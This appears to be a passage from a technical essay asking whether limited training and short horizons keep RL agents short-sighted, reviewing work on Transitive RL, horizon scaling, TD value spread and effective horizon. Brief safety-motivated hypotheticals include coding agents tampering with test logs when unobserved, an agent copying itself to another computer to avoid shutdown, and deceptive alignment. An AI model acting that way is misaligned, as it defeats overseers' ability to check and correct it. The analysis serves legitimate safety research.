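The idea is decades old, but it had mostly worked only in simple mazes and grid worlds. A learner that searches all states for the best midpoint w tends to choose one whose value it has overestimated. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) made the idea work on long robot tasks by considering only midpoints from the same recorded trajectory as the start and the goal, and by replacing the strict maximum with a softer preference for high values. The method picks midpoints at random, so uneven splits are likely,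 but the paper proves that in an idealised table the expected number of successive combinations is still at most log n / log(4/3) for a route of n steps, or about 24 for 1,000 steps.

The comparison covered three of the same robot tasks, with a billion recorded steps for each task and 1 million gradient steps for each method.

| Task | One-step | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze | 3% | 79% | 79% |
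| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 19% | 47% | 97% |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 13% | 37% | 51% |

Transitive RL also matched the best of six n-step learners on each task, and it does not require choosing n. With the data and the number of updates held fixed, changing the target raised success in the maze from 3% to 79%, so compute alone does not set the limit across these algorithms.

Transitive RL assumes that actions have predictable effects, and it overvalues distant goals when they don't. In *GTRL*, Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) give the example of a teleporter that is equally likely to send the agent to a place one step from the goal or to a place ten steps from it. Divide-and-conquer treats the lucky jump as something the agent can choose, so it values the starting state as if the goal were always two steps away. At γ = 0.99, that value is 0.980 instead of the correct 0.938. They prove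 that if the data include every possible transition, the method never undervalues a goal once it has converged, and that more data do not remove the overestimate.

It also never updates its estimate for a state and a goal that don't appear, in that order, in the same recorded trajectory, however long training lasts. Chowdhury and colleagues repair both faults by adding one-step targets, which average over lucky and unlucky outcomes and exist for every pair of state and goal. On mazes with random teleporters, their method succeeded 42% of the time on average, against 33% for Transitive RL. On tasks whose recordings had been cut into short pieces, the figures were 35% and 10%.

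Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, object that Transitive RL trains on segments of all lengths at random, so a long segment may draw on shorter ones whose values are still wrong. They argue that in the worst case this leaves a chain of dependent updates as long as the route. This doesn't contradict the proof of about 24 combinations, which concerns how many levels random splitting produces, not whether training visits them in a useful order. Jeon and Lee's method splits each route at its midpoint and trains the shortest segments first. It raised the best average score on the five hardest OGBench tasks from 55 to 64.

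Both 2026 methods still need ordinary backups to connect states that no single recording links. Jeon and Lee use n-step targets for this, and removing those targets lowered performance. Chowdhury and colleagues list their method's reliance on one-step backups for such pairs as a limitation. The slow spread of value through backups can therefore still restrict an agent that has to join many separate experiences into a plan longer than any of them. It matters much less when the data already contain complete examples of the long task.

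## Does training cost rise steadily with the horizon?

Longer targets get around the slow spread of value, but forecasters have a broader hypothesis that doesn't depend on bootstrapping. Under this "horizon length hypothesis", learning to do well over long periods takes more training by any method, roughly in proportion to the length of the period. If it is right, an AI system that matches people on short tasks will still do badly on long ones, and people would see extremely strong short-term abilities well before any system could carry out a long plan against them.

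### Horizon length in forecasting

The claim's best-known form comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. Her formula is

training computation = F × H × KPᵅ

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of its own experience, P is its number of parameters, and K and α are constants that she estimates from earlier results. H, which she calls the effective horizon length, is the average amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Slow consequences, noise and sparse rewards all lengthen H. Training requires KPᵅ stretches of experience of length H, so doubling H doubles the computation needed.

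Cotra applies the formula to a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She assumes a horizon of one hour, 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ operations per second. The formula then gives about 65 billion hours of practice and 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which she prices at $200 million. If a minute of play were enough to judge the model, the formula would give a cost of $3 million to $4 million.

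For transformative AI, she considered three ranges of H.

| Range of horizons | Median horizon | Median training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ operations |
| 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ operations |
| 8.8 hours to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ operations |

Cotra described H as her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought it might be long because transformative AI would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution shaped that ability over generations that lasted months or years. But she also listed reasons it might be short, one of which is that long-horizon behaviour can be simple. Suppose an agent with a complicated body is rewarded only for walking left for 10,000 steps. It needs many examples with quick feedback to learn to walk, but very few long ones to learn to go left. If it needs a million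 one-step examples and a hundred 10,000-step examples, the average length is about 2 steps.

However, the average is very sensitive to the mixture. Cotra also considers timescales from one second to a billion seconds, where the shortest gets a share q of the training data, the next gets the same share of the remainder, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes at q = 0.8 and 4.4 years at q = 0.2. Even at q = 0.8, more than half of the average comes from the longest timescale, which gets only about one in two million examples.

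Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her forecasts earlier, partly because of the potential for short-horizon training. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that forecasters can't use the hypothesis in practice, because they can't measure horizon length accurately and because techniques such as curriculum learning, which starts with easier tasks, save compute. A regulator who wanted to turn a compute budget into a maximum horizon would face the same problems.

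### Measuring the cost with handwritten digits

To test the hypothesis directly, researchers need a task whose horizon they can change while everything else stays the same. Such tasks are hard to find. Many arcade games reset so often that they amount to a series of short games, and limiting the number of moves in chess changes which strategies work.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, built an artificial task from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. On each step, the agent sees a random digit, names it, and receives a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Its answer doesn't affect later digits, so it would lose nothing by ignoring the future. The training algorithm still credits each answer with the rewards of later steps, discounted by γ. Hilton and colleagues set γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1) and varied the horizon h from 1,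 where γ is 0, to 256, where γ is about 0.992.

The algorithm, a form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy directly, making an answer more likely if the rewards that followed it were better than expected. Here the credit came mostly from observed rewards, with little bootstrapping, so the slow spread of value was not the obstacle. The obstacle was noise, as it is for Monte Carlo targets. At h = 1, the credit for an answer is simply its own reward. At h = 256, it also includes many later rewards, which depend on other digits and other answers. If each reward has variance σ² around its expected value, the later rewards add

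σ²(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) = σ²γ²/(1 − γ²) = (σ²/4)(h + 1/h − 2)

to the variance of the credit. This is zero at h = 1 and about 64σ² at h = 256, and for long horizons it grows almost in proportion to h.

Hilton and colleagues show that the variance of the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network, has the same form. One part does not depend on h, and the other is multiplied by h + 1/h − 2. Averaging over twice as many samples offsets a doubling of the variance, so the number of samples needed to reach a given skill should be an affine function of the horizon, a + bh. That is a fixed number of samples plus a constant number for each unit of horizon.

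Hilton and colleagues checked this by counting the steps that networks of different sizes needed to label 99% of the digits correctly. The counts followed a straight line closely, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the number of steps fell as the horizon grew, which they suspect was due to poorly chosen training settings.

If the fixed cost equals the cost of 100 units of horizon, raising h from 1 to 10 adds only 9% to the total. Training cost rises in proportion to the horizon only once the fixed cost is negligible, and Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether that ever happens in realistic tasks.

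Undertraining also had a different effect here than in the corridor. The corridor learner gets nearby values right first and distant ones later. The digit learner with a long horizon and too little training mislabels the current digit, because noise from later rewards obscures the reward for the current answer. It is worse at getting its immediate reward, but no less influenced by later ones. Even if the compute needed for training does grow in proportion to the horizon, we can't conclude that an agent trained with little compute will be short-sighted.

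Hilton and colleagues caution that their analysis assumes independent timesteps, which few real tasks have. This assumption removes any need to explore and makes later rewards add only noise, whereas in most tasks they also carry information about whether an earlier action was good. Hilton and colleagues speculate that the horizon that matters depends on how long rewards are delayed after the actions the agent is currently learning, and that γ sets only an upper limit on it. That delay could grow during training as the agent masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to those with slower feedback.

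### Few episodes, many computations

*Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) disproves Jiang and Agarwal's 2018 conjecture that the number of episodes needed to learn a task must grow in proportion to its length, even for a learner with a simple table. The paper considers tasks of H steps with a fixed number of states and actions, in which the total reward of an episode never exceeds 1. The learner has to find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The cap makes the comparison between task lengths fair, because without it longer tasks would have more reward at stake and the same ε would be a stricter requirement.

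Under these conditions, the number of episodes needed grows no faster than the cube of the logarithm of H. Raising H from a thousand steps to a million multiplies the bound by no more than eight.

Their algorithm evaluates whole policies without passing value back. It starts with a list of policies long enough to contain a nearly optimal one for any environment of the given size, then estimates how well each one performs, reusing old data wherever it can. Whenever the agent tries an action in a state, the algorithm records the outcome. To simulate a new policy, it looks up the policy's action in the current state, takes the earliest recorded outcome of that action it has not yet used, moves to the resulting state and repeats. It runs a policy in the real environment only if the simulation is too likely to run out of records. The number of episodes depends on the logarithm of the list's length,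 so even a very long list needs little data.

*Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) gives a sample complexity bound that does not depend on the horizon H but grows exponentially with the number of states.

These results are consistent with the digit experiment because they count episodes, while Hilton and colleagues counted steps. If we treat each block of h digits as an episode, a number of steps proportional to h is a constant number of episodes. Li and colleagues note that any algorithm needs at least on the order of H samples to find a nearly optimal policy, so the amount of experience still grows with the length of the task.

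An algorithm that needs few episodes can still need a lot of compute. The number of policies on the list is H/ε raised to a power that grows with the number of states and actions. With H = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and a power of only 10, that is 10⁴⁰ policies to evaluate. Later algorithms are more efficient, and some learn a model of the environment instead of testing a list. But a learner that runs ordinary value iteration inside its model still needs one round for each step it plans ahead. Those rounds take compute but no new experience, so a shortage of compute might make the learner short-sighted even where a shortage of data would not.

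The guarantee also holds the number of states fixed, but longer tasks often have more states. A corridor, for example, has one state per step. Wang and colleagues' bound contains the number of states to the fifth power, so making the corridor ten times longer could raise the bound by a factor of 100,000 or more. For tasks like this, the theory allows the training needed to rise considerably with length.

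### When longer is easier

Theorists often measure a learner by its regret, the reward it loses compared with an ideal strategy. Regret never shrinks as a task goes on, because the learner can't recover what it has already lost. But regret is a poor measure of how hard it is to get a good result, and a longer task can make that easier.

Extra time lets an agent correct its mistakes. A chess grandmaster who would win a slow game may lose to the same opponent at blitz speed. A manager who hires badly can replace the person later, so running a company for five years does not require getting every hire right. A language model that works through a maths problem in writing takes many more steps than one that answers immediately, and is more often correct.

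The length of a task can also be a poor guide to what an agent has to learn. Chess programs plan dozens of moves ahead, yet for a long time it was harder to get a robot to move a pawn without knocking over the other pieces. Data is one likely reason, since people have written far more about how executives make decisions over years than about the physics of picking up a cup. Exploration is another confounder, because an agent that would rarely complete a long chain of correct actions by chance can learn it easily from a recording of an expert.

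In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that the training needed for longer horizons may level off. People handle long projects by dividing them into smaller ones, revising the plan and picking up new skills as they need them. Once an AI system can do that, extending its horizon from a year to a hundred thousand years may take fewer new skills than extending it from a second to a day did.

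The evidence from language models is mixed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that OpenAI's research compute and the length of the software tasks its models can complete grew at nearly the same rate. But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models can handle tasks about 20 times longer when the results are easy to check.

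The hypothesis is a weak basis for safety because the relationship between length and difficulty varies with the task, the available data and the opportunities to recover from errors.

### Learning about the long term from short episodes

Training on short stretches of experience may also limit what an agent learns about the world. An agent that learns to predict what happens next from 15-second recordings may learn how objects fall and collide, but it will have little chance to learn how political movements form, because the factors that drive them hardly change in 15 seconds or aren't visible at all. An agent trained on 15-minute episodes might become very persuasive in a single conversation but fail to foresee that the people it misled would compare notes the following week and turn against it.

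The compute needed for training may not rise steadily with the horizon, because short episodes contain a lot of evidence about long periods. A building is visible in an instant, but explaining it requires a model to represent people who expected to use it for decades. Predicting what someone will do in the next ten minutes may require knowing that they plan to quit their job in the spring. Text makes this easier, because historians and journalists have already picked out the factors that matter over years and described them in a few sentences. An agent can also predict further ahead by chaining short predictions together. For example, a train journey lasts hours, but each minute follows from the one before in a familiar way.

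These replies work best where the slow factors leave visible traces. If running a company well depends on unwritten lessons that take years to become apparent, a system trained on short episodes may never learn them. Rare events such as financial crashes pose a similar problem, although a system trained on centuries of records could know far more about crashes than any individual does.

It is also unclear how much long-range understanding a dangerous action requires. An agent trying to avoid shutdown might be able to copy itself to another computer within 15 minutes and work out the rest later. A limit of a few seconds or minutes would protect against this better than a limit of a day.

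### Long-term skills and long-term goals

Long-horizon training looks impractical by a simple estimate. If a model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly one graded attempt per parameter, and each attempt lasts an hour, it needs more than 11 million years of experience. Developers therefore have to train mostly on short tasks with quick feedback, and some people conclude that current methods work against long-term goals.

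The count is a reason to expect slow progress on complex skills that people can judge only by long-run results. It is a much weaker reason to expect that a system won't pursue long-term goals, since a system can pursue a distant outcome without being good at achieving it. A model trained on short tasks can learn from text how companies, governments and research projects develop over many years. A small amount of further training could then direct that knowledge towards a distant goal.

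Much long-term planning may also consist of short stretches of reasoning about distant events, such as listing options, checking a plan for flaws and revising it. It is an open question whether forming new concepts or understanding a field in depth works the same way. People are bad at long tasks too, so a system with poor long-term skills might not be at much of a disadvantage against them.

Correcting a system's mistakes can even favour long-term goals, much as the outer loop did among the stamp-collecting agents. Suppose a company has 100 coding agents, of which 95 care only about the current task and five care about what happens next year. The 95 tamper with the test logs whenever they expect not to be caught before the task ends. Months later, the company discovers the tampering and replaces them with copies of the other five, which had behaved well because they expected the company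 to check eventually. All 100 agents now have long-term goals, without any training on year-long tasks.

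## Can distant rewards affect values without a chain of updates?

In the corridor, after 1,000 sweeps of a table, the cell 120 steps from the reward still had almost none of its true value. The one-step network in the humanoid maze did much better than a table could have, because all its estimates depend on the same weights. Shared weights could keep limited training from making values short-sighted, depending on how far they spread value and whether it reaches the right states.

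### One update, many states

A network has no separate entry for each state, so TD learning adjusts its weights w instead:

w ← w + α [Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)] ∇V(Sₜ)

The bracket is the familiar TD error. The gradient ∇V(Sₜ) lists how strongly each weight affects the estimate for the current state. Other estimates use those weights too, so they also move. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give the size of the side effect on another state s, which for a small step is roughly

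change in V(s) ≈ α × k(s, Sₜ) × TD error

The kernel k(s, Sₜ) is the dot product of the gradients of the two states' value estimates, and it is large when both estimates depend on the same weights in the same way. In a table of values, k is 1 for the updated state and 0 for every other state.

Suppose the corridor has a lamp at the far end, and the agent sees only how bright the lamp looks, a number we call "progress". Progress is 1 in the cell next to the reward and falls by 0.1% with each cell farther away. The agent's network is a single weight, and its value estimate for a cell is that weight times the cell's progress. As before, γ = 0.999, α = 0.1, the reward is 1 and the weight starts at zero.

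On the first trip, every TD error is zero until the agent collects the reward. The error is then 1, which raises the weight from 0 to 0.1 and gives every cell in the corridor a tenth of its correct value. Cell 120 rises from 0 to 0.089, more than four times what it gained from 1,000 sweeps of the table. After k trips, every cell has 1 − 0.9ᵏ of its correct value, whatever its distance from the reward, so 50 trips bring them all to 99.5%. This learner matches the Monte Carlo learner even though each target still covers only one step.

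This feature is unusually helpful because it fades at exactly the rate at which discounting shrinks the reward. But shared weights spread value to states that look alike, whether or not a route connects them, so the feature could also mislead. If a second corridor ended in a locked glass door with the same lamp behind it, its cells would gain just as much value on that first trip, although nobody could collect a reward there.

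### From nearby goals to distant ones

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study whether an agent that has learned only to reach nearby goals can also reach distant ones. They call this ability horizon generalization. Each agent learns a distance d(s, g), which measures how hard it is to get from state s to goal g, and takes the action that leaves the smallest distance to the goal.

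The central idea is planning invariance. Suppose the best route from your house to the station passes the church. A planning-invariant policy takes the same first step whether its goal is the church or the station. Splitting the trip into stages would not help such a policy, because it already acts as if the trip had been split.

Planning invariance follows from the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

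A route through a waypoint can't be shorter than the best route. True distances always satisfy this, but an ordinary network's estimates may not. A distance that satisfies it, and that may differ between the outward and return trips, is called a quasimetric. Some network architectures guarantee that the outputs form a quasimetric, whatever the weights. Myers and colleagues prove that an agent that minimises a quasimetric can always break ties between equally good actions so that it is planning invariant.

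They then prove by induction that such an agent can handle any distance. Suppose it acts optimally whenever the goal is closer than some distance c. If the goal is between c and 2c away, a best route to it passes through a waypoint less than c from the agent. Planning invariance means the agent takes the same action for the goal as for the waypoint. That action is optimal because the waypoint is close, so the agent acts optimally up to 2c. The same argument extends this to 4c, then 8c, and so on. If c is 10 metres, seven doublings cover 1,280 metres.

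Divide-and-conquer learning also doubled the distance at each step, but each doubling took another round of training. Here the doublings are steps in a proof about a trained agent, so they use no compute.

The proof makes the strong coverage assumption that the agent already acts optimally for every nearby goal from every starting state. The agent can then handle pairs of start and goal that it has never seen together, but the proof gives no guarantee about states it has never learned to handle. The assumption matters because planning invariance alone does not make a policy good. A policy that acts at random is perfectly planning invariant because it ignores the goal, but it does badly on both short and long trips.

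### How success fades with distance

Real networks satisfy these conditions only approximately, so an agent's success rate falls each time the distance doubles. Myers and colleagues describe this loss with a parameter η (eta), the fraction of its success rate that the agent keeps at each doubling. They assume that the agent always succeeds within its training distance and that η is the same at every doubling.

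They then define reach as the success rate added up over all distances, with the training distance as the unit. In the worst case,

reach = 1 + η(2 − 1) + η²(4 − 2) + η³(8 − 4) + … = 1 + η/(1 − 2η) for η < 0.5

Each doubling adds a band of distances twice as wide as the one before, while the success rate is multiplied by η. The total reach is finite if η is below 0.5, because each band then contributes less than the one before, and unbounded otherwise.

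| η | Reach | Success at 8 times the training distance | Success at 128 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.125 | 0.1% | 0.00001% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 6.4% | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | Unbounded | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | Unbounded | 51% | 21% |

An agent with unbounded reach can still be unreliable at reaching distant goals. At η = 0.5, its success rate is inversely proportional to distance, so it very rarely reaches goals that are far away. But the rate falls gradually, whereas the corridor table had a boundary beyond which the agent knew almost nothing. An agent with η = 0.8 that trained only on 10-metre trips would still complete a fifth of its 1,280-metre trips.

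Myers and colleagues measured η in a small maze. They first built tables from 3,000 random walks of 50 steps, which connected only 14% of the pairs of start and goal. They estimated distances from these walks, then shortened each one through waypoints until the triangle inequality held. With these distances, the agent's success hardly declined as goals got farther away. They then trained small networks by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise which states follow one another in the same walk, without bootstrapping. Networks that computed distance as the straight-line gap between two learned representations had an η of about 0.5, and a quasimetric network had an η of about 0.8. An ordinary network with neither structure did worse than both.

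In their harder test, a simulated four-legged robot with eight controllable joints, the "ant", trained for 100 million steps on goals at most 10 metres from the start and was then tested on goals farther away. No method generalized perfectly, but some success carried over, and how much depended on the learning algorithm and the form of the distance function. In a winding maze and with a simulated humanoid, the quasimetric network again kept more of its success than a standard network when the distance doubled.

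Myers and colleagues trained two contrastive networks on ten-step walks in an S-shaped maze and tested them on goals more than 100 steps away. The network that generalized better also had smaller TD errors throughout training, although neither was trained to reduce them. A network's estimates can therefore become more consistent over long distances without TD updates.

### When the spread fails

Myers and colleagues also prove that horizon generalization is not guaranteed. They construct a policy that acts optimally for every goal up to H steps away but takes a wrong action for a goal H + 1 steps away, so testing it only on the closer goals would not reveal the mistake. This is possible because the policy is not planning invariant, and ordinary networks are not guaranteed to be.

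Later experiments show that the structure of the network is not always enough. In *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained ant robots on recordings only 4 metres long and tested them in mazes of increasing size. The largest took up to 4,000 steps to cross, and only their method, which combines a quasimetric network with targets that look several steps ahead, succeeded there. In a giant humanoid maze, the full method succeeded 26.5% of the time, while the same network trained only on one-step targets succeeded 0%, despite its shared weights.

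TD learning can also fail when training doesn't cover the states an agent reaches at test time. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, trained agents to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of a grid, then tested them on moving boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter. A TD learner did this almost perfectly with one box but succeeded 0% of the time with four. Agents often carried one box towards the final quarter too early, which led to arrangements they had never seen. They did better on a test that kept them among familiar arrangements. After training to move two boxes while a third was already in place, they could usually move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo methods could too, and larger value networks narrowed the remaining gap between training and test performance for both Monte Carlo and TD learners.

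A quasimetric network, which allows distances to differ by direction, made results worse on this task. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suspect that this flexibility was an unnecessary complication, since every trip on their grid takes equally long in both directions.

A network's depth can matter more than its size. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) describes simulated ants that trained in a U-shaped maze with starts and goals at most 3 units apart. Networks with 4 layers reached only the easiest test goal, 4 units away, while networks with 64 layers sometimes reached the farthest. In a related maze, the 4-layer network seemed to judge distance in a straight line, so it gave high values to places separated from the goal by a wall. The 64-layer network's values followed the path around the wall. Adding depth also takes fairly few parameters. A network with 32 narrow layers has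 about 2 million, compared with 35 million for one with 4 wide layers. Depth didn't help when the networks learned from fixed recordings, and TD methods gained nothing from more than 4 layers.

Training on short trips may even be better than training on long ones. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, gave agents a perfect planner that always supplied a nearby subgoal. Agents trained by imitation with distant goals did much worse at reaching these subgoals than agents trained on close ones. Reinforcement learning agents suffered less. The explanation is that a distant goal gives little information about what to do next. If three objects have to end up in a box, there are six orders in which to move them, so knowing the final arrangement doesn't determine which one to pick up first. Training on short tasks, which takes little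 compute, can therefore give an agent the short-range competence that the doubling argument starts from.

### Does bootstrapping undo the sharing?

TD training can make a network behave more like a table. In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) measured interference, the effect of one state's update on the estimates for other states, in three Atari games. When they trained a network to copy the values of a finished one, each update also improved the estimates for states up to about ten steps before and after. With Q-learning, this effect was more than ten times smaller. The effect grew when the targets relied more on observed rewards and less on bootstrapping.

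*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. It splits the error in a table of values into patterns and shows that TD learning shrinks each pattern at a rate of 1 − γλ, where λ is close to 1 for patterns that barely change from one state to the next and can be as low as −1 for patterns that flip sign at every step. At γ = 0.999, the rate is 0.001 for an error that is the same everywhere and 1.999 for one that alternates, so the alternating error shrinks about 2,000 times faster. Monte Carlo learning shrinks both at the same rate. An agent whose values do not yet reflect a distant reward usually undervalues many neighbouring states by similar amounts, the kind of error that TD learning corrects most slowly.

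A network trained by TD therefore fits jagged targets early in training, and Lyle and colleagues argue that this teaches it to treat states separately. They tested this by updating Atari agents on one experience at a time and recording how the estimates for other states changed. Early on, updates affected many states. After 5 million frames, in games with frequent rewards, they looked much more like updates to a table. Networks trained without any reward kept their broad updates. Updates also had wider effects in policies trained by policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly.

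This partly restores the slow spread of value, but it doesn't help the case for undertraining much. The sharing was strongest at the start of training, and an agent with a small training budget stops near that point. Developers can also recover some of the sharing afterwards. Lyle and colleagues trained fresh networks to copy the finished agents, and in several games the copies did better than the originals on levels that neither had trained on.

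Later work has not settled the question. According to *StructRL* (2026), learning still moves outwards in layers, with states near the goal tending to become active in learning before more distant ones. But *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) finds that bootstrapping can also help. It reports that PPO handles unfamiliar pairs of start and goal better than imitation of recorded behaviour does, and credits TD learning for this. Because the comparison is with imitation, it provides little evidence on whether one-step targets spread value better than observed returns would.

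Even TD-trained networks are far from being lookup tables. Tang and Berseth cite a finding by Schaul and colleagues that one ordinary update changed the preferred action in about 10% of the states in an agent's stored experience. This is compatible with weak sharing, because a tiny change in value can reorder the actions. With γ = 0.999, reaching a reward one step later reduces its discounted value by only 0.1%.

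### Rewards other than goals

The doubling proof relies on the triangle inequality, which applies to goal-reaching because the value of a goal depends only on how far away it is. Most value functions lack this property. A value function for running a warehouse, for example, adds up many rewards and penalties, and no similar rule relates one state's value to another's through a waypoint. Myers and colleagues leave tasks specified by rewards, language or preferences to future work.

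Some tasks come close to goal-reaching, though. Suppose an agent has learned the distances between all the rooms of a building from short walks, and then finds a prize worth 10 in one of them. If nothing else in the building matters, it can work out the value of every room at once. A room 300 steps away is worth about 7.4 at γ = 0.999. An agent that wanted one large distant outcome, such as control of a server, would be in a similar position if it knew how to get from each stage to the next. But it would need a way to combine distances with rewards, which an ordinary Q-network does not have. If the rewards are spread along the way, the shortest route may not be the best, so distances alone aren't enough. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) adds that quasimetric methods usually need stronger assumptions about the shape of the value function than ordinary TD methods, and can do badly when those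 assumptions are wrong.

Value can spread to places where it doesn't belong when a network treats different positions as similar. Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, trained networks to estimate the values of positions in rooms with walls and reward zones. Positions on opposite sides of a wall have similar coordinates but can have very different values, and the networks gave them values that were too similar. With Monte Carlo targets, the error stayed close to the wall. With TD targets, each bootstrapped update carried it further, until a room with no access to any reward had a substantial value.

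They also calculated how far such an error travels. An agent walks along a line of states with no rewards, so every correct value is zero, but the network is stuck with a positive value at one end. If the agent steps away from that end with probability p and towards it otherwise, TD learning converges to values that shrink with each step by a factor of

r = [1 − √(1 − 4p(1 − p)γ²)] / (2pγ)

For p = 0.4, the share of the error that remains ten steps away is 5% at γ = 0.9, 64% at γ = 0.99 and 95% at γ = 0.999. The error spreads furthest when γ is close to 1, which is also where undertraining is supposed to keep agents short-sighted. These figures are for converged values, so more training doesn't stop the error from spreading.

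Coverage is a bigger obstacle for the outcomes that worry safety researchers most. In deceptive alignment, the payoff comes after people stop checking. That situation may never occur in training, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an agent to value it correctly. The agent could still value that situation because it resembles something familiar, and an agent that starts from a language model is familiar with many more things.

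### Can anyone predict the spread?

A developer who knew the kernel could calculate in advance how each update would change every estimate. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) come close to this in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, for an idealised network with infinitely wide layers, whose kernel stays fixed during training. They use the fixed kernel to derive an exact formula for how the values evolve under TD learning when the training data and targets change along the way. They tested the formula in a small grid world where every action has a predictable effect.

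The kernel of a real network changes as it learns, as the Atari measurements show. Its effect also depends on which states the agent visits and in what order. In a large environment, nobody could list every state whose value might change, and the dangerous ones may be those nobody thought of. Tang and Berseth describe the changes outside the training batch as uncontrolled, and propose a method that reduces but doesn't eliminate them.

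The spread is easier to measure after training, by testing the agent on tasks longer than those it practised. But a measured η is hard to extrapolate because it need not stay constant. An agent might keep 80% of its success between 10 and 20 metres and much more or much less between 640 and 1,280. A measured η also doesn't carry over reliably to another network. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, performance often jumped once networks passed a critical depth, which ranged from 8 layers in one task to 64 in another. Two developers with the same compute budget could choose depths on either side of such a jump and end up with agents that have very different horizons.

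## How far ahead must an agent look to act well over a long task?

An agent that runs k rounds of value iteration, starting from values of zero, acts as if it planned k steps ahead. The argument from undertraining depends on the assumption that such an agent will do badly on tasks much longer than k steps. But an agent can sometimes act perfectly over a long task while planning only one step ahead, if it has a rough idea of what tends to happen afterwards.

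In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) measured how much planning common benchmark tasks need when the rough estimate of future reward comes from an agent that acts at random.

### Judging actions by random play

Suppose each of the three cells in the corridor to the robot's prize has a side door. In each cell, the robot can walk forward or leave through the door, which ends the episode with no reward. Turning left at the junction still gives a coin worth 1, and reaching the end of the corridor still gives a prize worth 10. For simplicity, rewards are not discounted.

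A robot that turns right and then chooses at random reaches the prize one time in eight, because it has to choose correctly three times in a row. Turning right is therefore worth 10/8, or 1.25, under random play, which is more than the coin. In the first cell, walking forward is worth 2.5 and the door is worth nothing. If the robot always picks the action with the higher random-play value, it walks all the way to the prize. These values are poor estimates of the best possible return, which is 10 after a right turn, but they rank the actions correctly.

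With a fourth cell, the right turn is worth only 10/16, or 0.625, so the robot takes the coin. It can fix this by comparing pairs of actions and assuming random play only after the second. "Right, forward" is then worth 1.25, which is again more than the coin.

Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), an algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues introduce, does this without knowing the rules of the environment:

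1. At the first step of the task, list every possible sequence of k actions. If A actions are available at each step, there are Aᵏ sequences.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes. In each one, take the k actions and then act at random until the episode ends. Each of these random endings is a rollout.
3. Average the total reward over the m episodes.
4. Find the sequence with the highest average and permanently adopt its first action.
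5. Move to the next step and repeat, beginning every episode by replaying the actions adopted so far.

With k = 1, GORP acts greedily on an estimate of the random policy's Q-function. Raising k by one has the same effect as one round of value iteration on that Q-function. Unlike value iteration from zero, GORP includes rewards that come after the k-step plan, because the random policy's values cover the rest of the episode.

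### The effective horizon

If a task lasts T steps, GORP makes T decisions. For each decision it tries Aᵏ sequences, and for each sequence it plays m episodes of T steps. That comes to T²Aᵏm steps of experience, which we can also write as T² × A^(k + log_A m). The exponent suggests a way to combine planning and rollouts in one number:

Hₖ = k + log_A mₖ

Here mₖ is the smallest number of rollouts with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. The effective horizon H is the smallest Hₖ over all k, so GORP needs T²A^H steps with the best choice of k and m.

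For the robot in the three-cell corridor, A is 2. With k = 1, it needs seven rollouts per action to have an even chance of success, so H₁ is 1 + log₂ 7, or about 3.8. With k = 3, one rollout per sequence is enough, so H₃ is 3. This is the smallest value, so it is the effective horizon. It is only slightly shorter than the four-step task.

(The name has other uses. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "effective horizon" for 1/(1 − γ), which is the discount horizon, and Cotra's "effective horizon length" is a different quantity again.)

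Other tasks need much less lookahead. One example is a quiz with 100 questions and two possible answers to each. Every right answer scores 1, and a player who gives a wrong answer scores nothing from then on. GORP needs only one rollout per answer, because a right answer always adds at least 1 and a wrong answer adds nothing. The effective horizon is 1, and GORP learns the whole quiz in 200 games. An algorithm that tried every sequence of answers would need about 10³⁰ games.

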